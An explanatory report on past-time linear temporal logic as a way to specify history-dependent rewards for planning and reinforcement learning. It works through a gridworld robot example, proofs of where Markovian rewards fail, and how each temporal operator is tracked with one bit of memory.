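# Past-time linear temporal logic as a language for history-dependent rewards and intentions

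## Trajectories, rewards and the Markov assumption

Past-time linear temporal logic, or past-time LTL, is a formal language for statements about what has happened so far. It adds a few operators that refer to the past, such as "once", "historically" and "since", to ordinary propositional logic ("and", "or", "not"). It can express sentences such as "The door has stayed shut since the alarm rang". Each sentence is either true or false of any finite record of events, so a designer can use it to give a reward of 1 if it is true of what a robot or program has done and 0 if it is false. Researchers in planning, robotics and reinforcement learning (where a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards) use the logic for tasks where it matters how the system reached its current state.

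The logic is much older than this use of it. In 1957 the philosopher Arthur Prior published a logic with one operator for "sometime in the future" and one for "sometime in the past". Hans Kamp's 1968 dissertation added versions of "since" and "until". Amir Pnueli kept only the future operators when he proposed temporal logic for checking computer programs in 1977 (Vardi, 2008, *From Church and Prior to PSL*). Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck reintroduced the past operators in 1985. The 2020 survey *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues) credits them with observing that some requirements are easier and more natural to write when they refer to the past. *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past* (Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen, 2002) gives the example that whenever the alarm rings, there has been some problem earlier.

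Pnueli and the researchers who brought the past operators back wanted to check whether a program behaves correctly. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove attached numbers to past-time formulas to give a planner its rewards. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues worked in the opposite direction in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017), inferring the formula from examples of someone doing a task. According to *About Time* (2025), temporal logics and finite-state machines are now the formalisms that researchers use most for rewards that depend on history.

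### A robot on a grid

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues introduce their method with a small example that is rich enough to carry most of the theory. A robot moves on a grid of tiles, one tile at a time, north, south, east or west. Most tiles are plain. Yellow tiles are charging points, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water and brown tiles dry the robot off. The task has three requirements:

- The robot must reach a yellow tile.
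- It must never touch a red tile.
- If it has stepped on a blue tile, it must step on a brown tile before it goes to a yellow one.

The usual mathematical model for a problem like this is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a finite set S of states, here the tiles on which the robot can stand, with one of them, s₀, as the start. It has a set A of actions, here the four moves. A transition function Pr(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. On a slippery floor, for instance, "north" might move the robot north with probability 0.9 and leave it in place with probability 0.1. Finally there is a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state: say 1 on a yellow tile and 0 elsewhere. (Some papers let R depend on the action and the next state as well. That changes little, because all of it is still information about the present step.)

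A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind, a stationary policy π, assigns one action to each state, so the robot does the same thing every time it stands on a given tile. To compare policies one needs a single number per run, and the standard choice is the discounted return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at step 5 adds about 0.59 to the return, and the same reward at step 10 adds about 0.35, so the robot does better by charging early. Because moves can fail at random, the value of a policy is the expected return, an average over all the runs that could happen under it. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy beats, from any state.

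What makes MDPs tractable is an equation for the value of a stationary policy:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ Pr(s, π(s), t) V(t), summed over all states t.

The value of a tile is its reward plus the discounted average value of wherever the robot goes next. The equation contains no term for how the robot got to s. Bacchus and colleagues stress that value iteration and policy iteration, the classic algorithms for finding an optimal policy, rely on the value not depending on history.

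A trajectory, which many papers call a "trace", is the finite sequence of states and actions in one run of the robot. A history is the part of a trajectory up to and including the present step. A ten-step run has one trajectory but a different history at every step, each longer than the last.

Formulas describe tiles by propositions rather than coordinates. A proposition is a basic fact that is true or false at a step, such as "on a blue tile". A labelling function links states to propositions. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) defines it in the standard way, as a function from each state to the set of propositions true there. In the gridworld, it maps every water tile to {blue} and every plain tile to the empty set. A requirement about blue and brown therefore means the same thing on a new map with the tiles in other places, and only the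 labelling function has to change. However, a formula cannot distinguish two states with the same labels. If some of the water is deep enough to short the motor but is still labelled {blue}, no formula over these colours can single it out.

### One name for two assumptions

The word "Markov" in "Markov decision process" covers two separate assumptions, one about dynamics and one about rewards, which people often conflate. In *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018) state that the effects of an action depend only on the state in which the agent takes it, and that the reward depends only on the latest state and action.

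Work on past-time rewards keeps the claim about dynamics but gives up the claim about reward, for a practical reason. Bacchus and colleagues remark that for a robot it is usually not difficult to find a set of states in which the dynamics are Markovian, and that this is often the most natural way to describe what actions do. Rewards are harder to describe this way. Their example is a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for coffee beforehand. The reward depends on that earlier request, even though the request has no effect on how the robot carries the cup.

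Examples of history-dependent rewards are easy to find. Brafman and colleagues mention closing a door after opening it, and entering a restricted area only after getting permission. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) describes a care robot that must ensure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, with a penalty if the patient takes a second one in that time.

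The gridworld's drying rule belongs with them. A robot that has been in the water moves over the grid just as a dry one does, so the dynamics stay Markovian, and yet the two should not get the same reward for stepping onto the charger. (If wet wheels slipped more, the dynamics would depend on the past too, and a careful modeller would have to put wetness into the state anyway.)

Whether a reward is non-Markovian depends on the choice of states. If the state includes a moisture reading, "do not charge while wet" depends only on the current state. In principle, one can always make a reward Markovian by enlarging the state until it holds everything relevant about the past. But Bacchus and colleagues say that finding a good enlargement by hand takes "considerable cleverness", particularly when the result has to stay small enough to solve. They wanted the designer to write down the requirement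 and an algorithm to work out what information about the past to store.

### Rewards on histories

For this purpose they introduced the decision process with non-Markovian reward (NMRDP). Thiébaux and colleagues define it as identical to an MDP except that the reward function takes a finite sequence of states as its input instead of a single state. If the process has passed through s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the agent receives R(s₀, s₁, …, sₙ) at step n. Some definitions, including the one in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025), also put the actions in the sequence. The return is the same discounted sum as before, but the best action may now depend on what has already happened, so a policy in general maps histories to actions.

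Thiébaux and colleagues give an example with two states: s₀, where a proposition p is false, and s₁, where p is true. From s₀ the agent can choose action a, which leads to s₁ with probability 0.1, or action b, which leads there with probability 0.5; otherwise it stays in s₀. From s₁ it can stay or return to s₀. The agent receives a reward only the first time p is true. So the history (s₀, s₁) earns the reward and the history (s₀, s₁, s₁) does not, although both end in s₁.

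If the reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, a policy that always picks b in s₀ has a value V that satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × V), which gives about 0.82. Always picking a gives about 0.47. Once the agent has reached s₁, its later actions don't affect the value. A Markovian substitute that gives 1 for every step in s₁ still makes b the right choice in s₀, but the best plan afterwards is to stay in s₁ forever, which raises the value to about 8.2. The substitute therefore rewards the agent for staying in s₁, although the designer wanted to reward only reaching it.

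An MDP's reward function can be written as a table with one row per state. Bacchus and colleagues and Brafman and colleagues both point out that this is impossible for rewards on histories, because there are infinitely many histories, since every history can be extended by another step. Capping the length of a run makes the table finite but still too large to use. A robot with four moves can choose its first twenty in 4²⁰ ways, roughly 1.1 trillion.

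One solution is a language whose short expressions each describe a pattern and cover every history that fits it. For example, "coffee now, and a request at some earlier time" settles the reward for infinitely many histories. No language can do this for every conceivable reward, because there are uncountably many ways to sort histories into rewarded and unrewarded. A language has only countably many expressions, since each is a finite string. The hope is that the patterns people care about have short descriptions. Bacchus and colleagues do not claim that past-time LTL can encode all interesting rewards, but they argue from a list of common cases that it covers a large and useful class.

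### Specifications

Past-time LTL sorts histories into those of which a formula is true and those of which it is false. Thiébaux and colleagues put this as a contrast with ordinary logic: a propositional formula picks out a set of states, and a past-time formula picks out a set of finite sequences of states. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues build their whole treatment on such sets. They fix a length τ for all runs and define a specification φ as a set of trajectories of that length, the acceptable ones. The same symbol then serves for the set's indicator function, where ξ is a trajectory:

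φ(ξ) = 1 if ξ belongs to φ, and 0 otherwise.

That function gives the robot one binary reward for the whole trajectory, whereas Bacchus and colleagues check their formulas at every step and give a reward each time a formula is true.

Treating requirements as sets makes them easy to combine. The trajectories that satisfy two specifications are the intersection of the two sets, and the combined reward is the smaller of the two rewards, so the robot earns 1 only by meeting both. Nobody has to decide how much weight to give charging relative to avoiding lava. But a binary reward cannot by itself rank two acceptable runs. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that "run as fast as possible" is not a specification in their sense, but add that such a goal can often be recast as one. For example, if a runner risks losing at every step, "win the race" already gives the runner a reason to hurry.

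Here are six four-tile runs in the gridworld, with the verdict on each requirement.

| Run | Tiles in order | Reaches yellow | Never touches red | Dries before charging | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | plain, plain, plain, yellow | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| B | plain, blue, brown, yellow | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| C | plain, blue, plain, yellow | yes | yes | no | 0 |
| D | plain, brown, blue, yellow | yes | yes | no | 0 |
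| E | plain, red, plain, yellow | yes | no | yes | 0 |
| F | plain, blue, plain, plain | no | yes | yes | 0 |

In run D, the robot dries off on the brown tile too early and gets wet afterwards. Run F satisfies the drying rule because the rule restricts charging and the robot never charges.

Judging a complete run against any of the three requirements depends on its history. For example, the final tile of run E does not show that the robot crossed lava on the way. If the run ends as soon as the robot touches yellow or red, the last tile shows whether it charged or burned, so a Markovian reward is enough for the charging and lava requirements. It is still not enough for the drying rule, because runs A and C can end with the same move onto the same yellow tile but should receive different rewards.

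Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two bits of memory for the drying rule, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has ever charged while wet. The second bit is needed because their runs have a fixed length and continue after the robot charges. If every run stopped at the first yellow tile, the wetness bit would be enough.

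## Why some requirements need memory

A reward based only on the final move cannot enforce the drying rule. A short calculation shows that spreading rewards over the whole run also fails if each reward depends only on the current tile, as with a penalty for stepping into the water and a compensating reward on the drying tile.

### Swapping the second halves of two runs

Suppose two histories, h₁ and h₂, have the same number of steps n and end in the same state, from which the robot can follow either of two continuations, c₁ and c₂. The histories and continuations combine into four trajectories: h₁c₁, h₁c₂, h₂c₁ and h₂c₂.

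Write G for the return. Under a Markovian reward, what the robot earns during c₁ depends only on the states and actions in c₁, so

G(h₁c₁) = G(h₁) + γⁿG(c₁),

and the other three returns split up in the same way. Adding two of them gives

G(h₁c₁) + G(h₂c₂) = G(h₁) + G(h₂) + γⁿ(G(c₁) + G(c₂)) = G(h₁c₂) + G(h₂c₁).

So if two runs meet in a state and swap their continuations, the sum of their returns stays the same. The equation also holds without discounting, when γ is 1. With discounting, the histories need equal lengths so that every continuation starts at the same step and has the same weight γⁿ. Adding a clock to the state doesn't help, because both histories end at the same time.

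A small corner of the gridworld illustrates this. The robot can go from the start tile to a junction through a plain tile (h₁, dry) or a blue one (h₂, wet). From the junction, it can reach the charger through a plain tile (c₁) or the brown drying tile (c₂).

| Run | Tiles in order | Reward for the task |
|---|---|---|
| h₁c₁ | start, plain, junction, plain, yellow | 1 |
| h₁c₂ | start, plain, junction, brown, yellow | 1 |
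| h₂c₁ | start, blue, junction, plain, yellow | 0 |
| h₂c₂ | start, blue, junction, brown, yellow | 1 |

The returns of h₁c₁ and h₂c₂ sum to 2, and those of h₁c₂ and h₂c₁ sum to 1. A Markovian reward would make the two sums equal, so no Markovian reward on these tiles can give the four runs the returns 1, 1, 0 and 1, whatever its values or the discount factor.

The designer may not need those exact numbers, though. Suppose the reward is 2 on the first plain tile and on the brown tile, and 0 elsewhere, without discounting. Then h₁ and c₂ each earn 2, while h₂ and c₁ earn 0. The four returns, in the order of the table, are 2, 4, 0 and 2. Both sums are 4, as they must be, but the good runs all return at least 2 and the bad one returns 0, so a threshold of 2 separates them. Oddly, the highest return goes to a dry robot that steps on the drying tile for no reason.

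This separation works for these four runs but not for the drying rule in general. Suppose some tile has water on one side and a drying tile on the other, and the robot makes two short trips from it, each to a neighbouring tile and back, before it goes to charge. Let B be the return from a trip to the blue tile and D the return from a trip to the drying tile. Blue and then brown is acceptable, and brown and then blue is not, so a separating reward needs

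B + γ²D > D + γ²B,

which for γ below 1 means B > D. But two trips to the drying tile are acceptable and two trips to the water are not, so it also needs D + γ²D > B + γ²B, which means D > B. No reward can do both. Without discounting, the first inequality fails by itself, because its two sides are equal.

### A request that the robot sees only once

In a simpler task, separation fails with only four runs. A robot stands in front of a display that shows "A" or "B", each with probability one half. It then moves into a corridor, where it can't see the display, and from there enters room A or room B. It has to enter the room that the display showed.

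The process has five states: the display showing A, the display showing B, the corridor and the two rooms. A robot without memory is in the same state in the corridor whichever letter it saw, so it must enter room A with the same probability p in both cases. Its chance of success is

½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½,

whatever p is. A robot with one bit of memory can store the letter and succeed every time.

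The exchange equation applies here too. The two correct deliveries pair each request with its own room, and swapping their second halves gives the two wrong deliveries. So under any Markovian reward on the five states, the returns of the two correct runs add up to the same total as the returns of the two wrong runs. No Markovian reward can therefore put both correct runs above a threshold and both wrong runs below it, because the correct runs would then have a larger total.

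Even if a person watched the whole delivery and rewarded the robot correctly, a memoryless robot would still have to guess in the corridor. In the gridworld, however, a robot can satisfy the drying rule without memory by always going from the junction to the charger by way of the brown tile.

### Three senses of "express"

Whether a Markovian reward can "express" these tasks depends on what it has to match.

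Under the strictest condition, each trajectory's return must equal the 1 or 0 that the specification gives it. The exchange equation rules this out for both tasks.

One could require only that the rewards rank trajectories in the same order, whatever the exact returns. If ties must also be preserved, the drying rule still fails, because the three acceptable runs must share a return v, and the exchange equation then gives the unacceptable fourth run v as well. If every acceptable run only needs a higher return than every unacceptable one, suitable rewards exist for the four gridworld runs but not for the room request.

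The weakest requirement is that the reward has the same optimal policies as the task, so that an agent that maximises the reward does the task. Here I count a reward as adequate if every optimal policy under it succeeds.

 

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that requiring a reward to make a desired policy optimal is a weak requirement, because any stationary policy that picks one definite action in each state is optimal under some Markovian reward. A designer could just reward the robot for taking the brown route. But the designer would already have to know a good policy, and the requirement doesn't determine how the reward ranks the other policies. Skalse and Abate therefore require the reward to rank policies correctly. In a complex environment, training rarely finds the true optimum, so the reward also has to be right about the imperfect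 policies that training does find.

| What the Markovian reward has to match | Drying rule (the four runs) | Room request |
|---|---|---|
| The values 1 and 0 | impossible | impossible |
| The ranking of runs, including ties | impossible | impossible |
| Acceptable runs above unacceptable ones | possible | impossible |
| Only successful policies are optimal | possible | impossible |

In an MDP, some stationary policy always maximises the expected return of a Markovian reward. The last entry for the room request follows from this fact, which Skalse and Abate also use. In the corridor, the stationary policy is wrong half the time.

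### What Abel and colleagues proved

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examine whether Markovian rewards can express tasks in general. They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. The policies are all stationary and deterministic. For each kind, they prove that there is at least one environment (an MDP without its reward) and one task in it that no Markovian reward can express.

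Their proof uses two states, visited one after the other, with the same two actions available in each. The agent must use each action exactly once, in either order. This has the same structure as the room request, except that the agent must remember its own first action instead of the letter on the display. Any Markovian reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. A more familiar example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the robot may choose any of the four directions but must then keep to it.

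The paper also has an example with the same pattern as the drying rule. If three of the four policies are acceptable, no Markovian reward makes exactly those three optimal, but some Markovian reward ranks all three above the fourth. Abel and colleagues treat these as two separate standards, and in their experiments many tasks met the looser one but failed the stricter one. For each setting they tested, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no Markovian reward. The share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less similar. These environments are tiny and artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about practical tasks, but they suggest that the counterexamples aren't isolated cases.

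The paper also shows that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a suitable Markovian reward exists for a given environment and task, and can construct one if it does. This works because a run's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the (discounted) number of visits. Requiring one run to have a higher return than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming can solve a system of such inequalities. The exchange equation is the case where two pairs of runs have the same total visit counts for every state and action, so their total returns are equal whatever the rewards are.

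The theorem is an existence claim. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, informally restate it as holding for any finite environment, which is too strong. An environment with one state and one action has only one policy, and that policy is optimal under every reward.

Not every counterexample concerns memory. In one, the task demands a particular action in a state the agent never reaches, and no reward can enforce that because the action never affects the return. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) excludes such tasks from the start because it treats two policies as equally good if they produce the same histories with the same probabilities.

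### Where the boundary lies

Bowling and colleagues examine the "reward hypothesis" of the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, and they let the discount factor vary from step to step. They prove that a Markovian reward can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of expected utility. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, concerns memory. If someone prefers continuation A to continuation B, putting the same step t before both may change the strength of the preference, but only by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that depends on t alone.

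An earlier step can therefore weaken or erase a preference between two futures, but never reverse it. The room request needs a reversal, since room A is better after one letter and room B after the other. Variable discounting can't express the drying rule either. A dry robot still has to reach the charger, so the dry path can't have a factor of zero. But a dry robot succeeds equally whether it goes straight to the charger or crosses the drying tile first. A nonzero factor would then make the two routes equally good for a wet robot too.

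Some goals need memory even though they don't mention the past. Skalse and Abate prove that when an agent combines several rewards by some rule, a single Markovian reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. For example, an agent might choose at each step between a unit of one reward and a unit of another, and want the smaller of its two totals to be as large as possible. Its next choice should depend on which reward it has collected less of. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) similarly shows that combining Markovian objectives that discount the future differently generally produces a non-Markovian one. Its example is a procrastinator who will get work done only if repeated play earns nothing, so the reward has to depend on past play.

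Using several Markovian rewards at once, without merging them into one number, solves part of the problem. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some multidimensional reward characterises it. Such a reward could express the two-action task of Abel and colleagues, but it would not help the robot in the corridor, because the policy the robot needs is not a function of the five states.

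Results of this kind also depend on which policies one compares. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings of policies that each can produce. These ways include reward machines, which are finite-state machines that output rewards, and linear temporal logic with future operators. Each of these two can express a task that the other cannot, so one form of memory does not provide everything that another does. But the comparison covers only stationary policies, and that matters for the room request, which causes difficulty only when policies with memory are included. Every stationary policy succeeds half the time, so all of them tie, and a reward of 0 everywhere reproduces the tie.

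### Putting the history into the state

One can object that the designer can enlarge the state, as with the moisture reading. Once the state includes whether the robot is wet, h₁ and h₂ no longer end in the same state, so the exchange equation doesn't apply. Similarly, if the letter stays visible in the corridor, a memoryless robot can deliver perfectly.

The objection is correct, and it limits what the exchange argument proves. The argument shows that no Markovian reward can express the task with a particular set of states, but every task has some description of the world under which a Markovian reward can express it. Abel and colleagues explicitly assume that the designer receives the environment with its states already fixed, and they grant that rewards on histories would raise the question of whether the states should change too.

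Bowling and colleagues show that the four classic axioms are enough for a history-dependent reward, which at each step equals the change in the utility of the agent's history so far. In general, computing this reward requires remembering the complete history. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that a state space that stores histories tends to grow exponentially, a problem known as the "curse of history". By contrast, adding a single wet-or-dry bit only doubles the number of states.

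*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) shows how much of the past to keep when a decision maker has a finite horizon and preferences that depend on past states and consumption. Two histories can share one memory state if they end in the same physical state, the decision maker values them equally under every plan for the future, and both conditions still hold after any further step the histories share. Under Haskell's axioms, merging histories in this way gives the smallest memory that still allows step-by-step evaluation of plans.

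The same test works on the gridworld. As long as the robot has broken no rule, all dry histories that end on the same tile can be merged, and so can all wet ones. Once the robot has charged while wet, it can no longer earn the reward, so it doesn't matter whether it is still wet. The two bits that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count for the drying rule have four combinations, but only three cases need separate treatment. If runs have a fixed length, five conditions are enough for the whole task: one for a robot that has failed, and four for a robot that hasn't, depending on whether it is wet and whether it has charged.

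Working this out by hand was easy because the task is small and its rules are clear. Haskell's construction starts from a complete set of preferences over histories and plans, which a designer with only a sentence describing the requirement doesn't have. The algorithm of Bacchus and colleagues starts from that sentence, written as a past-time formula. For the room request, tracking the formula takes one bit, which records whether the display has ever shown A.

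## The past-time operators and the memory each one adds

The bit for the room request is the truth value of a short formula, O shownA. It reads "once shownA" and is true from the moment the display shows A. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the whole task is

(roomA ∧ O shownA) ∨ (roomB ∧ ¬O shownA).

The drying rule also needs the arrow → for "if … then". Logicians count p → q as true whenever p is false, so a rule that begins "if the robot is charging" is true at every step where the robot isn't charging.

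### Grammar and truth conditions

Past-time LTL has four common operators, and two of them are enough to define the other two. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022), in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, start from "yesterday" (Y) and "since" (S), with the grammar

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | Y φ | φ S φ.

A formula is a proposition p, the negation of a formula, two formulas joined by "and", a formula preceded by Y, or two formulas joined by S. Operators can therefore be nested, as in Y(a S ¬b).

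Each formula is true or false at each step i of a history s₀, s₁, …, sₙ:

- A proposition p is true at step i if it is one of the labels of sᵢ.
- ¬φ is true if φ is false, and φ ∧ ψ is true if both parts are true.
- Y φ is true at step i if there is a previous step (i ≥ 1) and φ was true at step i − 1.
- φ S ψ is true at step i if ψ was true at some step k ≤ i, and φ has been true at every step after k, up to and including i.

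A history satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the history's last step.

"Once" (O) and "historically" (H) are abbreviations. O a stands for true S a. Since "true" holds at every step, this requires only that a held at some step up to now. H a stands for ¬O¬a, which means that a has held at every step up to now. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues instead start from H and use it to define "once", which they write as P, but the operators have the same meanings.

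Papers differ on whether the past includes the present step. In this report it does for O, H and S, so O blue is already true while the robot stands on its first blue tile. To exclude the present, one writes Y O blue, "blue at some earlier step". *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) always excludes the present from "once" and evaluates a formula one position after the end of the sequence. A formula copied from one convention to the other can therefore change its meaning.

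Step 0 has no previous step, and the definition above makes Y a false there whatever a is. So ¬Y a and Y ¬a are different formulas, because at step 0 ¬Y a is true and Y ¬a is false. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti use this to mark the beginning of a history with the formula ¬Y true, which is true only at step 0.

In φ S ψ, φ must be true after step k but need not be true at step k itself.

### One bit per operator

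The truth conditions for O, H and S refer to steps that may lie far in the past, but a program that evaluates them doesn't have to store those steps. "Since" satisfies the equation

a S b = b ∨ (a ∧ Y(a S b)).

The formula "a since b" is true now if b is true now, or if a is true now and the whole formula was true one step ago. So evaluating it requires storing only one bit, the formula's previous value. The other operators have similar equations. In the table, m is the stored bit and m′ is its new value.

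| Operator | Bit before the first step | Update | Switches on if | Switches off if | Stays as it is if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y a | 0 | m′ = a | a | ¬a | never |
| O a | 0 | m′ = a or m | a | never | ¬a |
| H a | 1 | m′ = a and m | never | ¬a | a |
| a S b | 0 | m′ = b or (a and m) | b | neither a nor b | a but not b |

For O, H and S, the formula's value at the current step is the bit after the update. For Y, it is the bit before the update, which still holds the value of a from the previous step.

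The starting values matter, especially for H. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti give its one-step equation as H a = a ∧ Y(H a). Because Y is false at the first step, that equation would make H a false at every step. Their definition of H a as ¬O¬a instead leads to H a = a ∧ ¬Y¬(H a), which corresponds to a bit that starts at 1. The error doesn't affect their method, which stores bits only for Y and S and treats H as an abbreviation. The past-time library of Copilot, a language for writing programs that check a running system, uses the starting values in the table, which are false for "previous" and "once" and true for "always been".

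When operators are nested, the program works from the inside out. For H(a S b), it updates the bit for a S b, then uses the result to update the bit for H. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti prove that the stored bits and the current state's labels determine the truth of the whole formula. Havelund and Rosu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, had already automated this kind of calculation for checking software. Their algorithm turns a past-time formula into a program that tests a sequence of events in time proportional to the sequence's length. The memory it needs depends on the size of the formula but not on the length of the sequence. Such a program is a monitor, a finite memory that is updated at each step and shows whether the formula is currently true.

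As the last three columns of the table show, the bit for O can only switch on and the bit for H can only switch off, so each changes at most once in a run. The bit for S can switch on and off any number of times and hold its value for as long as necessary in between. The bit for Y can also switch on and off repeatedly, but it stores each value for only one step.

Y is the only one of the four that can count steps. If the labels at one step are the same as at the step before, the update for O, H or S produces the value the bit already has. Formulas without Y therefore can't distinguish a robot that spent one step on a tile from a robot that spent five there. That is convenient on a slippery floor, where a failed move leaves the robot in place and shouldn't affect whether it obeyed the rules. When timing does matter, Y is necessary. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti give g ∧ Y c as the pattern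 for achieving a goal g one step after a condition c, and nest further Ys for longer delays. For example, coffee that must arrive one to three steps after the request is

coffee ∧ (Y request ∨ YY request ∨ YYY request),

which takes three bits, one for each step of delay.

Counting this way takes many bits. In *The Σ-Chain Product*, Borelli, Bresolin and colleagues (2026) study machines made of "reset automata". Each input either sends a reset automaton to one fixed state or leaves it unchanged. All four bits in the table are of this type. In a cascade, each component can also read the states of the components before it, much as the bit for an outer operator reads the values of inner ones. A cascade of reset automata needs at least h components to recognise that a sequence has at least h symbols. An ordinary binary counter can recognise twenty symbols with five bits, but its bits have to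 flip from either state on the same input, which a reset automaton can't do.

### Building the drying rule

The formula for the drying rule grows out of three smaller ones.

O blue is true if the robot has ever been in the water. The formula yellow ∧ O blue is true when the robot is charging now and has been in the water at some time. The rule can be broken only at those moments.

At such a moment the robot must be dry, meaning it has stepped on a brown tile and has not touched blue since. The formula for this is ¬blue S brown. The operator S requires only one past visit to brown with no blue after it. If any visit qualifies, the most recent one does too, so the formula is true exactly when the robot has not been on blue since it was last on brown.

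An arrow between the two parts gives the requirement for a single step, and H extends it to every step so far:

H((yellow ∧ O blue) → (¬blue S brown)).

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give this formula. One can evaluate it by filling in a table from the top down, with a column for each step. In the first trajectory, the robot gets wet, dries off and then charges.

| Subformula | plain | blue | plain | brown | yellow |
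|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| yellow ∧ O blue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ¬blue | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ¬blue S brown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (yellow ∧ O blue) → (¬blue S brown) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the whole formula, with H | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *for comparison:* O brown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the second trajectory the robot visits the drying tile first and the water afterwards.

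| Subformula | plain | brown | blue | plain | yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O blue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| yellow ∧ O blue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ¬blue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ¬blue S brown | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (yellow ∧ O blue) → (¬blue S brown) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the whole formula, with H | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *for comparison:* O brown | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two runs contain the same five tiles and end on the same one. O blue and O brown are true at the end of both, so both runs satisfy the rule "if the robot has ever been wet, it must have visited a drying tile at some time", written H((yellow ∧ O blue) → O brown). The runs differ in the row for ¬blue S brown. In the second run, the bit for this formula switches on at the brown tile and off again at the blue one. The bit for O brown also switches on at the brown tile, but it can never switch off afterwards.

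### Why "once" and "historically" cannot replace "since"

Nesting "once" gives the same effect only for a limited number of changes between wet and dry. The formula O(brown ∧ O blue) is true if the robot was on brown at some step by which it had already been on blue. It is correctly true of the first run and false of the second, but it is also true if the robot visits blue, brown and then blue again, which leaves it wet. A further formula, O(blue ∧ O(brown ∧ O blue)), detects the second wetting, but it stays true after a second drying, so each further change needs another formula.

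No formula whose only temporal operators are O and H avoids this. Suppose such a formula contains n different subformulas that begin with O or H. The robot starts on a plain tile, then steps on blue and brown tiles in turn, starting with blue. Let h₀ be the history at the start and hₖ the history after the k-th coloured tile. The robot is dry after h₀, wet after h₁, dry after h₂, and so on.

Each of the n bits can change at most once, so there are at most n steps at which any bit changes. There are n + 1 steps from h₀ to hₙ₊₁, so at least one of them, say from hₜ to hₜ₊₁, leaves every bit as it was. Suppose the robot moves to a yellow tile after hₜ in one run and after hₜ₊₁ in another. The formula's truth value depends only on the stored bits and the new tile, which are the same in both runs, so its truth value is also the same. But the robot is wet in one run and dry in the other, so the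 formula is wrong in one of them.

The bound is tight for deciding whether the robot is wet now. The nested formulas above, continued to depth n, use n bits in total and track n changes correctly. So if all runs have a fixed length, as in the definition that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use, some formula with only O and H expresses the drying rule. That formula gets longer as the runs do, whereas ¬blue S brown needs one bit for runs of any length.

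Adding Y doesn't change the conclusion, but the argument needs more care because the bit for Y can change at every step. The run now has n + 1 rounds, each consisting of a blue tile, a plain stretch, a brown tile and another plain stretch. Each plain stretch has one more tile than the formula has Ys. The bits for O and H change at most n times altogether, so in at least one round none of them changes. Each Y reaches back one step, so from the end of a plain stretch, all the Ys together can't reach past the plain tiles. Within that distance, the labels and the O and H bits are the same in both of that round's plain stretches, so the Y bits at the two ends must also agree. If the robot then steps onto yellow, the formula has the same truth value in both cases, although the robot is wet after the first stretch and dry after the second.

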